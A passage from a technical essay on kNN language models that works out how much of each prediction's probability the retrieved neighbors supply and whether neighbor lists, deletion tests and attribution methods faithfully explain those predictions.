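They took the remaining errors as evidence that the system often fails to reach the right answer even with perfect retrieval. The interpolation weight could explain the errors more simply. For Llama-3 with the general datastore, they had used $\lambda = 0.1$. If they kept that value here, neighbors that gave the correct word a probability of 1 would guarantee it a probability of only 0.1 in the mixture, which means a perplexity of at most 10. The measured perplexities are just below 10, so the neighbors may have been nearly perfect. The base model would still supply 90% of the final probability, enough for a wrong answer to rank first in many cases.

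A higher fixed weight $\lambda$ wouldn't solve this with a general datastore. When Geng, Zhao and Rush used such a datastore and tuned $\lambda$ on labeled examples from these three tasks, the best value was close to zero.

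## Whether the retrieved neighbors explain a prediction

A kNN-LM can list the stored passages it used for a prediction, which an ordinary language model can't do. It is tempting to read the list as the reason for the prediction. Whether that is right depends on what the reader wants to know:

- How much of the word's probability came from the neighbors?
- Why did the search return these passages?
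- Why did the base model give the word the probability it did?

Only the question about the amount has an exact answer. The other two remain open because a network with hundreds of millions of parameters computes the keys, the query and the base model's prediction.

### How much probability the neighbors supplied

The mixture is a sum, so the neighbors' share of a word's probability is their term divided by the total:

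$$\text{share} = \frac{\lambda\, p_{kNN}}{\lambda\, p_{kNN} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{LM}}$$

For "development", the neighbors contributed 0.25 × 0.998 = 0.2495 and the base model contributed 0.75 × 0.124 = 0.093, so 73% of the mixture's probability came from the neighbors. The table gives the same calculation for three other examples from Khandelwal and colleagues and for three tokens whose average probabilities appear in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*. The last column compares the mixture with the base model alone.

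| Next word | From the neighbors | From the base model | Neighbors' share | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honour | 0.249 | 0.019 | 93% | +0.24 |
| development | 0.250 | 0.093 | 73% | +0.22 |
| Carmen | 0.156 | 0.125 | 55% | +0.11 |
| 1998 | 0.240 | 0.377 | 39% | +0.11 |
| song (average) | 0.131 | 0.316 | 29% | +0.03 |
| intoxicated (average) | 0.034 | 0.389 | 8% | −0.10 |
| FreeBSD (average) | 0.007 | 0.240 | 3% | −0.07 |

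The share is the fraction of a word's final probability that the neighbors supplied, and the change is how much retrieval raised or lowered that probability. The neighbors supplied 29% of the probability of "song", but the base model alone would have given the word nearly the same probability. For "FreeBSD", the neighbors supplied 3%, and retrieval lowered the word's probability because mixing removed a quarter of the base model's probability and the neighbors added back much less. The change equals $\lambda(p_{kNN} - p_{LM})$, so it is positive only when the share is greater than $\lambda$.

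The figures for the last three words are computed from averages over many occurrences, and a share computed from averages is not the same as the average share. In the invented example of a rare name that an article mentions four times, the neighbors supply almost all of the name's probability at the first mention and none at the other three. Their average share is 25%, but their share of the averaged probability is 13%.

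The neighbors' share of a word's probability also depends on $\lambda$, which developers choose to minimize perplexity. When $\lambda$ is 0.25, the neighbors supply more than half of the probability if they assign the word more than three times the probability that the base model does. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, the value Geng, Zhao and Rush used for Llama-3, the ratio has to exceed nine.

The same calculation works for a single neighbor, which adds $\lambda$ times its weight to the probability of the word that follows it. The closest neighbor for "Carmen" has a weight of 0.356, so it supplied 0.089 of the word's total probability of 0.281, or 32%. The second-closest neighbor is followed by "opera", so it took probability away from "Carmen".

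Most of the nearest passages can therefore favor other words. For one occurrence of "FreeBSD" in Nishida and colleagues' test text, the three nearest passages continued with "the", "Perl" and "a", but for one occurrence of "song", all three continued with "song".

### Why the search returned these passages

The search returns a passage because its key is close to the query, but the distance is a single number that doesn't show which features of the text made them close.

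In the rugby example, the test passage and the closest stored passage share at least Joseph Warbrick's name, a mention of the Natives, the phrase "the first New Zealand team to" and the final words "impact on the". Any of these could account for the match. To find out which, one would have to change the test passage, for instance by replacing Warbrick's name, and check whether the search still ranked the same stored passage first.

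Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed an image classifier that finds the 75 nearest training images at every layer of a network and predicts from their labels. They argued that this makes predictions easier to interpret because people can look at the neighbors.

One of Papernot and McDaniel's examples was a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a widely used image classifier had labeled "basketball". Earlier researchers had treated the error as a sign of racial bias. The ten nearest training images of basketball showed seven black players and three white ones, often with a ball in the air that resembled the football. The pair guessed that the ball mattered, so they cropped it out. The classifier then labeled the photograph "racket", and the nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players on green backgrounds.

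The neighbors suggested several possible causes, including the ball, skin color and the position of the arms, but couldn't show which of them affected the prediction. Cropping the photograph then gave evidence that the ball did, though it didn't rule out an effect of skin color. Papernot and McDaniel also searched only within the predicted class, so every neighbor was bound to support the label.

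Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, followed similar steps with text. They trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model wrongly predicted a contradiction for a pair of sentences that mentioned a white shirt and an orange shirt. The nearest training examples also mentioned colors and were correctly labeled "contradiction".

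Retrieved neighbors also led Rajani and colleagues to suspect that BERT had learned to associate colors with contradictions. They tested this with a separate method, LIME, which alters the input and estimates how much each word affects the prediction. LIME gave the color words high importance, which supported their suspicion.

The size of a kNN-LM's neighbor list makes it difficult even to guess why the model made a prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, counts nearest-neighbor methods as transparent, but notes that a person can't reproduce the calculation when the number of neighbors is very large, and that only the algorithm's steps remain transparent when the features or distance functions are complex. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes that in high dimensions the neighbors may be too complex for people to interpret directly.

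A kNN-LM exceeds both limits. With 1,024 neighbors and at least 1,536 tokens of context for each key, a person would have to read about 1.6 million tokens to see all the retrieved context behind one prediction. When one neighbor has 99.8% of the weight, the rest hardly matter. But for the mushroom sentence that continues with "develops", no neighbor has more than 3.1% of the weight, so a person would have to read at least 30 passages to cover 90% of the neighbor distribution.

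### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

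In the rugby example, the neighbor about anime and manga adaptations supplied only 0.00000023 of the correct next word's probability. A reader looking for the source of the prediction might well pick it, because it has the right next word and matches the end of the test passage more closely than the Warbrick sentence does.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinions of an explanation should play no part in testing whether it is faithful, because people readily judge whether it is plausible instead. Better performance by users isn't evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust, though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system produced them.

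They also say that a design's claim to be "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other explanation. For a kNN-LM, the claim holds only for the neighbor term. The neighbors' weights are terms in the sum, so an accurate report of them is a faithful account of the neighbor term, but not of the base model's term or of the network that placed the keys where they are.

One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind existing tests is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This seems wrong for kNN-LMs. Chiang and colleagues found hidden states from which an ordinary output layer nearly reproduces a kNN-LM's predictions, but only the kNN-LM adds up the weights of stored passages, even when the outputs match. If the assumption were right, their result would cast doubt on any explanation based on neighbors.

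Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between tasks and between individual inputs. The neighbors' share of a prediction's probability is a rough measure of that degree. For example, the retrieved passages account for most of the probability of "honour" but hardly any of the probability of "FreeBSD".

### Deleting neighbors from the datastore

One way to check a neighbor's importance is to delete it and recompute the prediction. This requires no training, and the result is exact. Suppose the neighbor has weight $w$ and supports a word to which the neighbor distribution gives a total of $p$. After the deletion, the remaining weights scale up so that they add up to 1 again. The word's probability under the neighbor distribution then falls by

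$$p - \frac{p-w}{1-w} = \frac{w\,(1-p)}{1-w}$$

This ignores the passage that moves up into the last place on the list, which usually has a tiny weight.

Deleting the closest neighbor lowers the mixed probability of "Carmen" from 0.281 to 0.229. This drop of 0.052 is smaller than the 0.089 that the neighbor supplied, because deleting it gives more weight to the other neighbors followed by "Carmen". Deleting the neighbor followed by "opera" raises the probability of "Carmen" to 0.297.

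If every neighbor is followed by the same word, $p$ is 1 and stays at 1 when any one neighbor is deleted. A test that deletes one neighbor at a time would therefore make each of ten equally weighted neighbors look useless, even though each supplies a tenth of the neighbors' contribution. Data Shapley, one of the methods covered in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026), deals with such overlaps by using cooperative game theory to divide credit among training examples.

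A simpler solution is to delete all copies of a passage together. Near-copies are common in Wikipedia, so deleting one sentence may only move another version of it up the ranking. Removing overlapping sequences from the whole WikiText-103 datastore was a test of this kind, and it eliminated most of the gain. Running the same test on a single prediction would show whether it depends on one repeated passage or on looser similarities with many passages.

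Deleting the best neighbor can also leave most of the neighbor distribution on a wrong word. If the four neighbors published for the rugby example were the whole list, deleting the Warbrick passage would give "district" 77% of the neighbor distribution. The mixed probability of "development" would fall from 0.34 to about 0.09, below the base model's 0.124. Comparing the full system with the base model therefore doesn't measure the effect of deleting the best neighbor and leaving the others in place.

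Rebuilding the FAISS clusters after a deletion could change which other passages the search finds, so the test should keep the clusters and compressed keys as they were.

### Deleting a passage from the training text

With a same-text datastore, deleting an entry removes only part of a passage's effect, because the base model also trained on the passage. Training on the Warbrick passage may have affected the probability of 0.124 that the base model gave to "development". It also affected, probably very slightly, the hidden states that serve as keys and queries. A passage in a new-text datastore has neither effect, so deleting its entries removes its whole influence on the prediction.

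Separating the effects in the same-text case would require four versions of the system, with and without the passage in the training text and in the datastore. The versions allow these comparisons:

| What stays fixed | What changes | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base model trained on the passage | Whether the datastore contains it | What the lookup adds to a model that has already learned from the passage |
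| Base model not trained on the passage | Whether the datastore contains it | What the lookup adds as new text |
| Datastore without the passage | Whether the base model trained on it | What the base model learned from the passage |
| Datastore with the passage | Whether the base model trained on it | What training adds when the lookup is also available |

Only the comparison in the top row is possible with a single base model. The others require training another model and recomputing the whole datastore, because retraining changes every key.

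Rajani and colleagues claimed that their method traces a prediction to the training examples "responsible" for it. To test this, they ranked the training examples by how often their search returned them, deleted the top 10% from a set of 1,666, and retrained BERT. Its performance fell by an average of 4.6% over three runs, compared with 1.2% when they deleted the same number at random. Deleting 30% lowered performance by another 6%, compared with 4% for random deletion.

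So the examples that often appear as neighbors were more useful for training than random ones. But the experiment didn't test Rajani and colleagues' conclusion that a model's prediction for a *specific* test example is highly correlated with its neighbors. Examples near many others may be typical of the data, in which case removing them would make the model worse in general, whether or not a given prediction depended on its own neighbors.

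Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, tested individual predictions. For each of 500 test images, they deleted the nearest 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 training images and retrained the network from scratch. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles).

On MNIST, the network's prediction matched the label of the nearest training image in 99.8% of cases. But deleting that image and retraining changed only 0.8% of predictions, and deleting 20 images also changed 0.8%. Neighbors' labels can thus almost always match the predictions even when the predictions hardly depend on those neighbors. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggested that the remaining training images contain enough information to make up for the loss.

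On CIFAR-10, deleting a single image changed 21.2% of predictions, while deleting 20 changed 19.5%. If the missing neighbors had caused the changes, deleting more of them should have had a larger effect. The loss on the test image also fell in about 70% of cases. Ordinary variation between training runs, or some difference between the original network and the retrained ones, probably explains most of this. Retraining with the same number of random images removed would have helped measure that variation, but Yadav and Chaudhuri didn't include this control.

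The same difficulty would affect a retrained kNN-LM. Two base models trained on the same text with different random seeds make noticeably different predictions, so a single retraining run can't isolate the effect of one sentence.

### Similarity and influence

Training-data attribution is the study of which training examples made a model behave as it does. Its best-known tools are influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if the model were retrained without a given example. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* notes that checking these estimates rigorously requires retraining the model, which takes too much compute to do repeatedly for large language models. Researchers therefore also judge attribution methods by how useful they are for other tasks, such as finding the training passages that state a fact.

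These evaluations give conflicting results. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25, a search method that ranks passages by shared words without using the model, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. This may be partly because a passage can state a fact clearly without having had much influence on the model. Retraining is also an imperfect standard, because its results partly reflect the randomness of training.

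*Under the Influence* (2026) adds that previous tests on the pretraining data of language models didn't verify whether high-scoring examples had the property of interest. An example could score highly because it shares with the query some other feature that often occurs alongside that property. Nearest neighbors have the same weakness. The two rugby passages, for example, share several features.

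Recent papers also disagree about what retrieved neighbors show. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, describes retrieval by similarity as a way to identify "the most influential training samples". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that ranks training data by similarity in the model's internal representations. The paper claims only that the ranking shows which data the model represents similarly, and says that a claim about influence would require estimating the effects of retraining. This weaker claim fits Yadav and Chaudhuri's results better.

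The retrieved neighbors explain part of a kNN-LM's prediction because they directly supply part of the final probability. For the base model's part, they show only which stored contexts have similar hidden states. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using a single type of attribution may give an incomplete view of the training data's influence. When the datastore holds the same text the base model was trained on, a fuller account would combine the neighbors' weights with an estimate of what the base model learned from each passage.

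### What each cause of the gain implies

The proposed causes of the perplexity gain differ in how much the retrieved passages themselves matter, so they affect what a reader can conclude from seeing those passages. The neighbors' share of any particular word's probability is the same whichever cause is correct.

If the datastore helps by remembering particular passages, a single neighbor can be evidence of what produced a prediction. For example, the near-copy of the Gallipoli passage has a high weight, which means that the system relied on it. Even then, a neighbor can support a prediction without being relevant. One neighbor for the U2 tour of 1997–1998 is about construction delays in the El Niño winter of the same years, and it supports "1998" with a weight of only 0.0015.

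"Carmen" is a less clear case. The test passage says that a singer appeared as Micaela, a character in that opera. The closest stored passage is about Mahler bringing new operas to a theater, and the published excerpt doesn't mention Micaela. The excerpt is good evidence that "Carmen" can follow "Bizet's", but not that Micaela is a character in *Carmen*.

If Xu and colleagues' datastore instead works as a larger output layer, a token's many keys together determine where in the space of hidden states that token is likely. A single key would mean little more by itself than one number in a trained weight matrix. Showing the passage it came from would suggest that the prediction had a specific source, when it actually reflected a statistical pattern. However, the experiments gave little support to this output-layer explanation.

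Averaging the base model's predictions with those of a second language model, which retrieves no passages, can lower perplexity as much as averaging them with the neighbors' predictions. The average improvement therefore doesn't prove that the system needed the retrieved text. For a single word, though, the neighbors still contributed their share of the predicted probability, even if another predictor could have replaced them.

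To the extent that the choice of key matters, the improvement comes from the representation. The attention-side state can improve predictions through an ordinary output matrix, without any stored text. The neighbor list then mainly shows which contexts have similar attention-side states. A system with the same base model and stored text could return a different list if it used output states as keys.

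The search is approximate, so it would be wrong to present the listed passages as the most similar ones in the training text. But replacing them with the results of an exact search would explain the prediction less well, because the list would then include passages the system never used. An accurate report also has to use the same distances and temperature the system used to make the prediction.

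If lookup helps by overcoming irrelevant detail, comparing a neighbor with the test passage shows which differences didn't prevent a match. For example, the two Gallipoli passages describe Anzac Day slightly differently. The comparison may show what the model treats as equivalent, but it doesn't show why the model ignored those differences, or that they caused the base model to assign "honour" a probability of only 2.5%.

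When a network is trained to imitate the neighbors, each passage's contribution to a prediction can no longer be calculated exactly, because the network's weights combine what it learned from the whole collection. One could still search for passages similar to the current context, but they would not be terms in the sum, so the search would show only that they are similar.

### The case for and against reading neighbors as explanations

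Most methods for tracing predictions to stored or training text estimate the text's importance after the fact. With a kNN-LM, people can see directly how much each retrieved passage contributed, read the passage and trace it to its source. Anyone with the datastore can check that contribution by deleting the entry. Deleting the main neighbor for "honour" could lower the word's probability from 27% to as little as 2%. In an ordinary causal sense, then, the system gave the word 27% because the datastore contains this passage. That explanation is correct even though nobody can say exactly why the network treated the passages as similar.

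A neighbor list also shows whether the stored text supports a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel used this to detect unfamiliar inputs. On images of letters, an ordinary digit classifier had an average confidence of 33%, while their score for support in the training data averaged 6%. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some training examples and used disagreements between BERT and the nearest neighbor to help find them, with a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.73. Neighbors can be useful for both purposes even if they don't faithfully explain the network's predictions.

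For most words, however, the base model supplies most of the probability. The neighbors' share equals $\lambda$ when they and the base model assign the word the same probability, and it is smaller when retrieval lowers the word's probability. Wang and colleagues found that retrieval lowered the probability of 58% of tokens, so the neighbors' share was less than $\lambda$ for those tokens. A convincing list of passages beside every word would therefore usually describe the smaller part of the calculation. The base model also computes the query and the keys, so even the neighbors' part depends on a process that the list doesn't explain.

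These objections rule out treating the list of neighbors as an account of how the system reasoned. They don't affect the narrower claim that certain passages supplied a certain amount of probability. To support that claim, a system should display the neighbors' share of the probability with each list, show the passages that support the predicted word instead of just the closest ones, and report how the prediction changes when all of those passages are deleted together. If the share is only a few percent, as for "FreeBSD", it may be better to show no passages.

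Such a report could be particularly useful when the answer is wrong. In Geng, Zhao and Rush's supermarket example, deleting the stored passage about Asda would show whether that passage alone caused the mistake. If the answer stayed wrong, the next step would be to delete the other passages that support "Asda".
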